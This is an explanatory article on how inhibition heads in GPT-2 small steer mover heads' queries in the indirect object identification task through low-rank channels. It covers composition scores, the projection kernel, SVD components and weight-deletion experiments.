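# Low-rank communication channels from inhibition heads to mover head queries

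## How inhibition heads and mover heads work together

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these, called *mover heads*, copy an earlier word by attending to it and making it more likely to come next. *Inhibition heads*, which lie in somewhat earlier layers, lower the mover heads' attention to certain words, so the mover heads copy something else.

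Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) reported in *Talking Heads* that inhibition heads influence mover head queries through a very small part of the available space, and that this part can be found by inspecting the model's weights. Most detailed knowledge of the mechanism comes from GPT-2 small, which is tiny by today's standards, and much of it comes from a single artificial task about names.

### What a head reads and writes

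At every token position the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the *residual stream*. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the token's position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model makes its prediction by comparing the stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. A head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 7 added if its weights pick it up and nothing in between has cancelled it.

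Attention heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one position to another. Each one does so with four small matrices:

- The query matrix turns the stream at the current position into a *query*, a list of 64 numbers.
- The key matrix turns the stream at the current position and at each earlier one into a *key*, also 64 numbers. The dot product of query and key, divided by 8, is the attention score for that position. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to one.
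- The value matrix turns the stream at each of those positions into a *value*, again 64 numbers, and the head averages the values according to the shares.
- The output matrix expands that average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at the current position.

There is no nonlinearity between a head's value and output matrices, so one can multiply them in advance to get the *OV matrix*, which is 768 by 768 and determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position. Multiplying the query and key matrices gives the *QK matrix*, also 768 by 768. It takes two stream vectors, one from the position that attends and one from the position it might attend to, and returns the attention score before the division by 8. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the two matrices do separable jobs, with QK determining where a head attends and OV determining what it moves from there.

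An OV matrix compresses its input to 64 numbers, so most of the 768 dimensions it could read from don't affect its output, and everything it writes lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. This means the matrix has *rank* 64, as does the QK matrix.

### The names task, token by token

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one:

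> John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary". This task is called *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two names' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. A simple way to do the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that's left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this.

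At the first "John", there is nothing to discard yet. At the next token, "and", two *previous token heads* (2.2 and 4.11, meaning layer 2, head 2 and layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) add information about the token just before, so the stream at "and" now contains some information about "John". Nothing relevant happens at "Mary".

*Duplicate token heads* 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" back to the first, and write a signal at the second "John" that marks the repeat and the position of the earlier copy. *Induction heads*, including 5.5, produce much the same result indirectly. They attend from the second "John" to "and" because of information that previous token heads wrote there.

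At the final "to", the model has to produce a name. The four inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, attend from "to" to the second "John" (with an average attention of 0.51), read the signal there, and write a vector into the stream at "to". They hardly need to attend to the first "John", because the information about it has already reached the second. The mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 then form their queries from the stream at "to", which now includes what the inhibition heads wrote. They attend less to "John", give "Mary" an average attention of 0.59, and copy "Mary" into the prediction. There is good evidence that these heads copy names. When Wang and colleagues passed names through their OV matrices, the same name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

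Wang and colleagues used *path patching* to show that the inhibition heads act on the mover heads' queries. They ran the model on a names sentence, but replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement took effect only along the direct path from that head to the mover heads' queries. Replacing the output of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10 significantly reduced the model's preference for "Mary", and replacing all four at once shifted the mover heads' attention back towards the first "John".

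They looked at queries in particular because both names first appear before "John" is repeated, and a token's stream never receives anything from later tokens. The keys at "Mary" and the first "John" therefore can't contain the information that "John" occurs twice, but the query at "to" can, because it comes after the second "John".

The account also suggests a way to trip the model up, namely to repeat *both* names. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, so that the passage was just as long but only "John" recurred, the figure was 0.4%. (They concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.)

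The circuit seems to describe the main route to the answer well, but to be a poor guide to the other parts of the model that could produce it. Running the circuit alone, with every other head's output held at an average, retains 87% of the logit gap. But when Wang and colleagues disabled all three mover heads, the gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Wang and colleagues did not explain why the inhibition heads attend where they do.

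The inhibition heads matter as a group, so they are also easy to overlook when scored individually. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge attribution patching, a fast automatic method for finding circuits, leaves out some of the four when set to return a small circuit, because each head gets a low score on its own.

The task can be solved without this relay. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models only on a symbolic version of the task, with six names and a fixed sequence of six tokens. A model with one layer and two heads reached perfect accuracy. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names and the other wrote roughly the correct name minus the wrong one, so the wrong name cancelled when the model added the outputs.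 With only one layer, neither head could send information to the other. The chain from duplicate token heads to inhibition heads to mover heads is therefore something GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text, and another model might do the task differently. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affect its answer do not attend to the names.

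### Three ways for one head to affect another

An earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's query, its key or its value. Elhage and colleagues call these the three kinds of composition, and the names circuit happens to contain an example of each:

- In *query composition*, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and so where the later head attends. Inhibition head 7.9 does this to mover head 9.9.
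- In *key composition*, the earlier head's output changes the key at some position, and so how much attention that position attracts. Previous token head 4.11 does this to induction head 5.5, which is why 5.5 attends to the "and" after the first "John".
- In *value composition*, the earlier head's output changes what the later head picks up and moves. Duplicate token head 3.0 does this to inhibition head 7.9.

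Query and key composition both change attention patterns. Value composition leaves them unchanged and makes the two heads act like a single head that moves information in two hops.

Query composition has a simple algebraic form, and most of the work on the inhibition heads relies on it. Call the stream at "to" *x* and the stream at some earlier token *y*. Leaving aside the division by 8 and a rescaling that the model applies before each read, the mover head's attention score for that earlier token is

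```
score = xᵀ · QK · y
```

*x* is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have written at "to". The score is linear in *x*, so it is also a sum, with one term for each earlier part. If head 8.6 wrote the vector *o*, its term is *o*ᵀ · QK · *y*. *o* comes mostly from applying the OV matrix of 8.6 to the stream at the second "John". Head 8.6 therefore influences the mover head through two matrices in a row, its own OV matrix and the mover head's QK matrix.

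For inhibition to happen, the term must be lower for the first "John" than for "Mary". Only the difference matters, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output. For example, if the mover head would otherwise split all its attention equally between the two names, and the inhibition heads lower the score for "John" by 2, "Mary" gets 88% of the attention and "John" gets 12%.

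Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, used this additivity to divide up the credit for a prediction. Their method needs only an ordinary run of the model, without patching. On 100 names prompts, they ranked the heads that feed the mover heads, separately for queries and for keys. Inhibition heads had a median rank of first among the inputs to the queries and appeared there in every case. Among the inputs to the keys, their median rank was tenth, and they appeared 48% of the time. The other two links were also as expected, with duplicate token heads ranking first among the inputs to the inhibition heads' values and previous token heads ranking third among the inputs to the induction heads' keys.

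Chen and colleagues point out that the model may not depend on a contribution even if it is large. Parts of layer 0 received high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name was repeated, and the rankings exclude that layer. The result is convincing mainly because path patching, which unlike this method intervenes on the model, had already identified the same three links.

The weights show a similar chain. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained a decomposition of GPT-2 small's weight matrices into hundreds of thousands of small pieces. Each piece reads one direction and writes another, and the training used no labels from the known circuit. Pieces of duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to the values of inhibition head 8.6, and output pieces of 8.6 fed the query side of the mover heads. When they deleted one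 pair of pieces from the query and key weights of 8.6, much of its attention to the repeated name disappeared. That deletion tests how 8.6 locates the name, but the evidence for the step from 8.6 to the mover heads is their map of which pieces interact.

### Splitting a matrix into single directions

There is an older and much simpler way to take a weight matrix apart, which needs no training and no text. The *singular value decomposition*, or SVD, writes any matrix as a sum of pieces that each do one thing. A piece measures how much of the input lies along one particular direction, multiplies that amount by a fixed strength, and writes the result along one particular output direction. Such a piece has rank one. The input directions of the pieces are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Here is a 2 by 2 matrix with its two pieces:

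```
[ 3  0 ]     [ 1.5  1.5 ]     [  1.5  -1.5 ]
[ 4  5 ]  =  [ 4.5  4.5 ]  +  [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

The matrix maps the vector (1, 1) to (3, 9), with the left-hand piece producing all of the output and the right-hand piece returning zero. It maps (1, −1) to (3, −1), and this time the output comes entirely from the right-hand piece, while the left-hand piece returns zero. Any other input is a combination of these two vectors. For instance, (1, 0) is half of each added together, so the matrix maps it to half of (3, 9) plus half of (3, −1), which is (3, 4). The left-hand piece stretches vectors along its input direction by a factor of about 6.7, and the right-hand piece by about 2.2. These factors are the pieces' strengths, or *singular values*. Setting one piece's strength to zero removes that piece without changing what the matrix does to vectors along the other input direction.

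The OV matrix of a head in GPT-2 small has rank 64, so it has 64 pieces with a strength above zero. Merullo and colleagues call these pieces *components* and number them from zero, starting with the strongest, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest component of head 8.6. Strength measures only how much the head amplifies a direction and doesn't indicate whether any later head reads that direction.

Each inhibition head can write in 64 separate directions at "to", and the four heads together can write in up to 256. The QK matrix of mover head 9.9 can read a query along 64 directions of its own. Path patching swaps a head's entire output, so it shows that 8.6 influences 9.9 but not which part of the output is responsible. The mover head's query might depend on a blend of all 64 directions in that output, on a dozen of them, or on only one.

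## Measuring how strongly one head writes into another's query

Without running the model, one can estimate from the weights how much of an inhibition head's output a mover head can pick up. The usual method multiplies the inhibition head's OV matrix by the mover head's QK matrix and reduces the product to a number between 0 and 1, called the *composition score*. In trained models, a high score is weak evidence that two heads work together, and heads with a middling score may still do so.

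### The query-side term

From here on, stream vectors are rows, and matrices multiply them from the right. In this notation, the same attention score, before the division by 8, is *x* · QK · *y*ᵀ, where *x* is the stream at "to" and *y* is the stream at an earlier token.

Take inhibition head 8.6 as the writer and mover head 9.9 as the reader. Head 8.6 writes at every position, so it has contributed to both vectors. Call its contribution at "to" *o* and its contribution at the earlier token *p*, and let *x′* and *y′* be everything else in the two streams. Multiplying out (*x′* + *o*) · QK · (*y′* + *p*)ᵀ gives four terms:

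```
  x′ · QK · y′ᵀ     no contribution from 8.6
+ x′ · QK · pᵀ      8.6 acts through the key
+ o  · QK · y′ᵀ     8.6 acts through the query
+ o  · QK · pᵀ      8.6 acts through both
```

Both names first appear before the repeat, so anything that 8.6 passes on about the repeat has to come in through *o*.

If *u* is the average of the stream vectors that 8.6 attends to, then *o* = *u* · OV, and the query-side term becomes

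```
u · OV · QK · y′ᵀ
```

The vectors at the two ends change with every sentence, but the product OV · QK in the middle is fixed once training ends. Elhage and colleagues call products like this *virtual weights* because they act like a direct connection between two parts of the model that may be several layers apart. If every direction that head 8.6 can write were at right angles to every direction that 9.9's queries can read, the product would be zero, and 8.6 could not act directly on 9.9's query to change where 9.9 attends, whatever the text.

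Applying the same steps to the second term gives OV · QKᵀ, which governs the key side. The fourth term doesn't need a separate measure, because Wang (2026) proved in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that it vanishes whenever the query-side or key-side product does. (This is not the Wang who was first author of the work on the names circuit.) In GPT-2 small, the fourth term is never more than 0.35 times the weaker of those two products, measured on a common scale.

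The query-side and key-side products are easy to mix up because they differ only by a transpose and papers use different conventions. Merullo and colleagues write vectors as rows, and note that their OV is strictly VO, since the value matrix acts first. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, as does Wang. With columns, the query-side product is QKᵀ · OV, and omitting the transpose gives the key-side score instead.

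### The composition score

The composition score for the query side is

```
‖OV · QK‖ / (‖OV‖ × ‖QK‖)
```

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It measures the typical length of a matrix's outputs when its inputs point equally often in every direction. Dividing by the two separate norms prevents a head from getting a high score just for having large weights.

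It is easiest to see what the score measures when each head uses a single direction. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the direction one head writes and the direction the other reads, ignoring the sign. It is 1 if they coincide, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are at right angles. For heads with many directions, the squared score is a weighted average of the squared cosines over all pairs of directions:

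```
score² = sum over all pairs of  (reader's share) × (writer's share) × cos²(angle)
```

A direction's share is its squared strength divided by the sum of the squared strengths for that head. If a writer has two output directions with strengths 3 and 1, their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. A reader that reads only the stronger direction gets a score of 0.95, and one that reads only the weaker direction gets 0.32. The second reader receives its signal just as cleanly, but its score is a third as high because most of what the writer can produce is in the other direction.

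Scoring whole matrices is a problem if heads communicate through a small part of what they write. Merullo and colleagues first tried the score on whole matrices, using pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that path patching had already shown to interact. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than pairs involving a random head. For example, the scores for inhibition head 7.9 were little help in identifying the other heads in the names circuit.

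Averaging can hide a narrow channel badly. Suppose a writer and a reader each use 64 directions of equal strength in a stream of 768 dimensions. If the two sets of directions are randomly oriented, the score is about 0.036. If one direction is identical in both heads and the rest stay random, the score rises only to about 0.039, because the perfect match is just one of 4,096 pairs. Real heads have unequal strengths, so a shared direction will show up more clearly if it is among the strongest in both heads, and even less clearly if it is weak. This is a good reason to score directions one at a time, as Merullo and colleagues went on to do.

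### How high is high?

Wang proved that if one rotates either head's directions at random, the squared score averages exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the stream. For GPT-2 small, *d* is 768, and the square root of 1/768 gives the figure of 0.036. The strengths affect how much the score varies around this average, but not the average itself. The variance also has an exact formula, so one can calculate how many standard deviations any pair lies from chance.

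Wang used this to score all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. For query composition, 61% of pairs scored at least two standard deviations above chance, and 27% scored at least two below. In an untrained model of the same shape, both figures were 2%. Six other models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern, with 48% to 70% of pairs above chance and 10% to 33% below.

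Most pairs score above chance, so it means very little that a particular pair does. The imaginary pair with one shared direction would be about 8 standard deviations above chance, which is below the median of 18 among the pairs in GPT-2 small that lie above chance.

Scores below chance mean that training has turned the later head's reading directions away from what the earlier head writes. Wang calls such pairs *avoidant*. In Pythia-160m, a model about the size of GPT-2 small with public checkpoints from throughout training, 73% of query-side pairs were above chance after 1,000 steps and none were below. The avoidant pairs appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and made up 16% by the end of training.

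In GPT-2 small, avoidant pairs are concentrated among the heads of layers 7 to 11, which include all the inhibition heads and mover heads of the names circuit. This would be consistent with these heads mostly using different directions and sharing only a few. It is far from proof, because the layer-by-layer figures pool query, key and value composition, and individual pairs may depart from the trend.

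### A map of the exceptional pairs

Chance is therefore a poor threshold for deciding which pairs are connected. Wang compared each pair with others that had the same type of composition and were the same number of layers apart. For example, the query-side score from head 8.6 to head 9.9 is compared with the scores of the 1,583 other pairs in neighbouring layers. A pair counts as an edge of the map if its score is far enough above its group's median, with the cut-off set so that at most about 5% of the selected edges should be false positives.

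Across the three types of composition, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate edges passed. The result doesn't depend much on how the spread within a group is estimated, as long as outliers can't inflate it. An alternative robust estimate selected 987 edges, all but one of which were among the original 1,051. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation would have removed 61% of the edges, because the strongest pairs widen the distribution they are compared against.

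The method assumes that real channels are rare, so it uses the typical pair of heads in each group as the baseline for "no channel". If most pairs do communicate, the map shows only the exceptional ones, and a missing edge is not evidence that two heads don't communicate.

Wang then linked any two heads with at least one edge between them and used a standard algorithm to sort the heads into communities with many internal links. This produced five communities of between 19 and 38 heads. In all ten runs of the algorithm, mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 fell in the same community as the five heads that behave most strongly as induction heads. Mover head 10.0 never did, even though it does the same job as the other two in the names task.

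The diagram of the communities includes the inhibition heads, but Wang reports no finding about them and doesn't say whether any edge runs from an inhibition head to a mover head. Two heads can share a community without being directly linked, so membership in the same community wouldn't show whether such an edge exists.

Of the map's communities, only the induction community was tested by intervention. Holding the outputs of its 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to predict the second copy of a repeated random sequence, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched sets of random heads. Doing this to the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%. The map also correctly ranked previous token head 4.11 as the strongest key-side writer into each of these induction heads, a better result than Merullo and colleagues got with whole-matrix scores. This may be because the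 key-side link uses many directions. When Merullo and colleagues split the matrices into components, they found standout components for query and value composition, but none for the key-side link from 4.11 to induction head 5.5. A score that averages over all directions should do best on a channel that uses many of them.

### Leaving out the strengths

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, attribute the noise to a different feature of the composition score, its weighting of directions by strength. A few strong directions can dominate the score, so two heads can score highly just because those directions happen to align. Their alternative, the *projection kernel*, ignores strength and measures how much two subspaces overlap.

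The projection kernel measures the overlap between two subspaces. On the query side, these are the 64 dimensions that the earlier head can write and the 64 dimensions that the later head's query matrix can read. The first angle between them is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way among the vectors at right angles to those already chosen, until there are 64 angles. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines. It is 64 if the subspaces are identical, and 5 if they share exactly five dimensions and are otherwise at right angles. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 small would give 5.33 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If all the strengths in the composition score are set equal, multiplying the score by 64 and squaring the result gives the projection kernel.

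The two measures broadly agree on GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.885 across all query-side pairs. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, however, the correlation is −0.251. (Some of this drop comes from the selection. Picking pairs that rank highly on at least one of two measures tends to push the correlation between them down.)

The projection kernel detects part of the channel from the inhibition heads. Its 20 highest query-side pairs include inhibition head 8.10 to mover head 9.6, and 8.10 to 10.1 and 10.6, two of the backup heads that can take over the copying. The ranking uses no names, prompts or activations, so it independently supports the path patching results.

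To compare measures more systematically, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads by each measure, and checked how early in the ranking the heads with known roles in the names task appeared. They summarised each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They did the same for two other small models, and included a simpler version of the composition score that uses only the output and query matrices but keeps the strengths. These are the query-side results:

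| Measure | GPT-2 small | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.358 | 0.247 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.140 |
| Simpler composition score | 0.245 | 0.266 | 0.152 |

In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads counted as hits, so a random ranking would score about 0.25. The ordinary composition score did no better than chance, which supports Merullo and colleagues' complaint. The simpler version hardly improved on it, so most of the gain in GPT-2 small seems to come from ignoring the strengths. In BLOOM-560M, about half of the gain came from dropping the key and value matrices.

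However, the test gives a measure credit for finding heads that belong to the circuit, whether or not the two heads in a pair interact. It also uses the raw weights, whereas Wang first merges the fixed parts of layer normalization (the rescaling that the model applies before each read) into them. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that such preprocessing changes composition scores substantially, so the poor result may not carry over to the scores behind the map.

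There is also a reason to keep the strengths. A query direction that no key ever matches has no effect on attention and has zero strength in the QK matrix. The composition score therefore leaves it out, but the projection kernel counts it in full.

The projection kernel doesn't solve the problem of narrow channels either. If two otherwise random subspaces shared one direction perfectly, its value would rise from 5.33 to about 6.17. A pair near the top of the ranking, like heads 8.10 and 9.6, therefore probably overlaps in several directions, and the total doesn't show which of them the inhibition signal uses.

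### What no weight score can show

Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". Head 8.6 may be able to write along a direction that 9.9 reads, yet write almost nothing there on most text. The Frobenius norm weights all input directions equally, but Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that real residual stream vectors lie more along some directions than others. A pair can therefore score highly because of inputs that rarely occur.

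The composition score also has no sign, so an inhibition head would get the same score as a head that raised the mover head's attention to the same word by as much as the inhibition head lowered it. Part of a high composition score could also come from directions that raise or lower every token's attention score equally, which doesn't change the attention pattern because adding the same amount to every attention score leaves the softmax output unchanged.

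Layer normalization also complicates the measurement. Before a head reads the stream, the model subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. One can merge everything except the division into the weights and biases. The standard deviation depends on the text, but at any one position it is the same for every writer, so it changes the size of each writer's effect on a given mover head's query there but not which writer has the largest effect. Because the standard deviation depends on the whole stream, including what head 8.6 wrote, removing that write slightly rescales everything else the mover head reads.

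Many newer models use *rotary position embeddings*, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the tokens' positions, so no single QK matrix covers every distance between two tokens. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. It doesn't affect GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the stream at the start, but it does affect Pythia, and Wang's figures for Pythia leave the rotation out by using the plain product of the query and key weights.

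Finally, a strong connection may be unrelated to the behaviour under study. When Merullo and colleagues scored single components against mover head 9.9, the highest-scoring component in the model was 8.3.0, which belongs to a head outside the names circuit. Deleting it changed the difference between 9.9's attention to the correct name and to the repeated name by less than 0.01.

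## Finding the channels by splitting heads into single directions

Merullo and colleagues got a much clearer signal when they scored each of a head's 64 components separately. In every inhibition head of GPT-2 small, one component matches what mover head 9.9 reads far better than the others. Deleting that component from the head's weights made 9.9 worse at avoiding the repeated name for every inhibition head except 7.3.

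### One score per component

For inhibition head 8.6 and mover head 9.9, the procedure is:

1. Take the SVD of 8.6's OV matrix. This gives 64 components, each with an input direction *a*, an output direction *b* and a strength *s*.
2. Compute the composition score between each component and the QK matrix of 9.9, which stays whole.
3. Look for components that score far above the rest of the head.

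With *a* and *b* as row vectors of length one, a component is the matrix *s* · *a*ᵀ · *b*. Putting this into the composition score gives

```
score = ‖s · aᵀ · b · QK‖ / (‖s · aᵀ · b‖ × ‖QK‖)
      = ‖b · QK‖ / ‖QK‖
```

The strength cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, and the input direction drops out because it has length one. The score therefore depends only on the direction the component writes in and on what head 9.9 reads.

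The scores of the components also explain the score of the whole head. Regrouping the sum over pairs of directions that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive gives

```
(whole-head score)² = sum over components of  share × (component score)²
```

where a component's share is again its squared strength divided by the head's total. Suppose a writer has strength 10 along a direction e1 and strength 1 along a direction e2 at right angles to it, and a reader reads only e2. The shares are 100/101 and 1/101, so the whole-head score is the square root of 1/101, or about 0.10. Scored separately, the first component gets 0 and the second gets 1. The whole-head score makes the two heads look almost unconnected, even though the reader picks up everything that the writer puts along e2.

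Real scores are less clear-cut, because a component can only score 1 if the reader reads nothing else. In the earlier imaginary pair, with 64 equally strong directions on each side and one in common, the shared component scores 0.125, the others score about 0.036, and the whole head scores 0.039. The shared component is easy to spot only when compared with the rest of its head.

The SVD is of 8.6's own OV matrix, rather than the product OV · QK. It gives directions that 8.6 writes to the stream at "to", which carries the message, and these directions stay the same whichever later head one compares them with. One can also delete such a direction from the weights or add it to the stream by hand. Decomposing the product would instead give input directions that describe what 8.6 reads at the second "John" and output directions that describe what 9.9's keys read at earlier tokens. Neither is a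 direction in the stream at "to". The drawback of using the OV matrix is that a head need not communicate along its own singular directions. If a channel does not align with any one of them, several components will get middling scores and none may stand out.

### What the score leaves out

Because the strength cancels, a component can score highly and still write next to nothing. In the example above, the second component would still score 1 if its strength were 0.001. What one component of 8.6 actually adds to 9.9's attention score for an earlier token, leaving aside the rescaling and the division by 8, is

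```
s × (u · aᵀ) × (b · QK · yᵀ)
```

Here *u* is the average of the stream vectors that 8.6 attends to, and *y* is the stream at the earlier token. The component score reflects only the typical size of the last factor. The contribution is small if *s* is small, or if the text produces only a small component along *a*.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a single head passes information from one token to another only if the two tokens activate matching singular directions in its QK and OV matrices and the strengths of those directions are not negligible. The component score doesn't account for the strength of the writing direction.

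*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) doesn't normalise at all. It uses the plain norm ‖OV · QK‖ as the strength of the query-side connection between two whole heads, to map the heads of models including Llama-3.1-8B as a network. In the example, the writer's large strength along e1 would have no effect on this norm. But the norm doesn't correct for the size of the weights, which varies systematically with depth. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the norm of the QK matrix is large in layer 0 and falls with depth, while the norm of the OV matrix rises.

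This problem goes away when all the components come from one head and are scored against one reader. The unnormalised score of a component is *s* × ‖*b* · QK‖. It would be useful alongside the normalised score because it indicates whether a well-matched component is also strong enough to matter. Merullo and colleagues report only the normalised score and rely on edits to the model to show which components matter.

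### The channels in GPT-2 small

Component 8.6.2 scores five standard deviations above the average component of its head. (If that average includes 8.6.2, none of the 64 components could score more than 7.9 standard deviations above it.) It also scores far higher against 9.9 than head 8.6 as a whole does. Each of the other three inhibition heads also has a single dominant component. Merullo and colleagues used 9.9 as the only mover head for simplicity, and report that the choice doesn't matter much.

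These are the links they examined within the names circuit:

| Writer | Reader | Type of composition | Components that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition head 7.3 | Mover head 9.9 | Query | One |
| Inhibition head 7.9 | Mover head 9.9 | Query | 7.9.6 |
| Inhibition head 8.6 | Mover head 9.9 | Query | 8.6.2 |
| Inhibition head 8.10 | Mover head 9.9 | Query | 8.10.1 |
| Duplicate token head 3.0 | Inhibition heads | Value | 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 |
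| Previous token head 4.11 | Induction head 5.5 | Key | None |

(The paper prints 8.10.1 as 8.6.10 in one place, apparently by mistake.)

None of the three named inhibition components is the strongest in its head, so inspecting only the top component of each head would miss all three. Component 7.9.6 is the seventh strongest in its head.

For duplicate token head 3.0, the reader's matrix is an OV matrix, since the signal enters through the inhibition head's values. Merullo and colleagues scored the components of 3.0 against component 7.9.6, and two were clear outliers. They also tested these two directions on long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates inserted. The directions separated the duplicates from the other tokens quite well, so the signal isn't specific to names.

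This channel may not really be two-dimensional. Component 7.9.6 reads only one direction, and 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 write at right angles to each other, so both can score highly only if that direction is a mixture of the two. For 7.9.6, the channel therefore has one dimension, which the SVD of head 3.0 splits in two. Both dimensions would matter if another inhibition head read a different mixture, which could be the case.

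No component stands out in the link from previous token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, plausibly because the link needs many directions. An induction head has to work for any repeated token, so the previous token head must pass on which of tens of thousands of tokens came before. Signalling to a mover head which of two names to avoid should take far fewer directions.

The link is active when the model runs. Chen and colleagues traced the credit for a prediction back through the model, comparing prompts that repeat a name with matched prompts in which all three names differ. Head 4.11 supplied 2.9% of the credit reaching the induction heads when a name was repeated and 0.5% when none was. A missing outlier is therefore poor evidence that two heads don't communicate.

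Their results also support the two links where components do stand out. The share of credit that 3.0 supplies to the inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2% when no name was repeated. On the mover heads' query side, the inhibition heads still appeared in every case and kept a median rank of third even when Chen and colleagues put the layer 0 heads back into the ranking. These rankings use the actual activations, so unlike the component score, they account for how much each head writes. But they rank whole heads, so they can't show that 8.6.2 is the part of 8.6 that matters.

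Larger contributions tend to have larger causal effects. In five Pythia models, Chen and colleagues cut the connections from individual parts of the model to later attention heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Within a layer, this drop in performance had an average rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the model, with the interaction score that the method starts from.

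### Deleting a component from the weights

To test whether inhibition depends on the components that stand out, Merullo and colleagues deleted them from the weights. The edit has four steps:

1. Write the inhibition head's OV matrix as **U** · **S** · **V**ᵀ, where **U** holds the 64 input directions, **V** holds the 64 output directions, and **S** has the strengths on its diagonal.
2. Set one strength in **S** to zero, which gives **S′**.
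3. Split the result back into two matrices, **U**√**S′** and √**S′** **V**ᵀ, and use them as the head's new value and output weights.
4. Run the edited model on names sentences.

The new matrices look very different from the old ones, but their product is the same except for the deleted component. The edit doesn't change the query and key weights, so the inhibition head still attends to the same tokens.

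The outcome measure is the *inhibition score*, which is 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to "Mary", −1 if it all goes to the first "John", and 0 if the two get equal amounts.

Deleting the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%. The unedited model averages about 0.7, so if these are relative falls, the score dropped by 0.05 to 0.10. The drop is modest, but each edit removed only one component from one head and left the other three inhibition heads intact. Within a head, the effect was mostly concentrated in one or two components. This is good evidence that the component score can be used to identify directions that matter, because it is computed from the weights alone, while the inhibition score is measured by running the model.

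The exception is head 7.3, where deleting the top component had little effect. Wang and colleagues found through path patching that 7.3 does affect the mover heads. The other inhibition heads may make up for the loss, or the component may write too little on these sentences to matter, even though 9.9 could read it well. The deletion doesn't distinguish these explanations. Merullo and colleagues left 7.3 out of their later work on lists, partly because of this result.

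Setting a component's strength to zero removes both the part of its output that is the same on every sentence and the part that depends on which name is repeated. Replacing the output with its average would have isolated the signal more cleanly. The inhibition score also measures only one mover head's attention, and the model's final answer could change by less because other heads readily take over the copying.

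### An inhibition head in Pythia-160m

Merullo and colleagues repeated part of this work on Pythia-160m. Path patching on the names task gave evidence for one inhibition head, 6.6, which acts on a mover head, 9.5. GPT-2 small has four inhibition heads, so the two models seem to divide the job differently. However, a single component again dominates, in this case 6.6.2. (Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, so the query-side scores for it are less exact than those for GPT-2.)

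An induction head, 4.11, writes strongly into the direction that 6.6.2 reads, but Merullo and colleagues did not investigate this link further. This head is unrelated to the previous token head in GPT-2 small, which is also numbered 4.11.

They used Pythia's public checkpoints to follow the channel through training. In the finished model, the output of 6.6.2 has one sign when the first name is the one to avoid and the opposite sign when it's the second. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in this respect, projected the activations at each checkpoint onto the finished component, and counted a pair as separated if its two sentences fell on opposite sides of zero. This measures when the model starts using the final direction, so it would miss an earlier version of the channel that used a different one.

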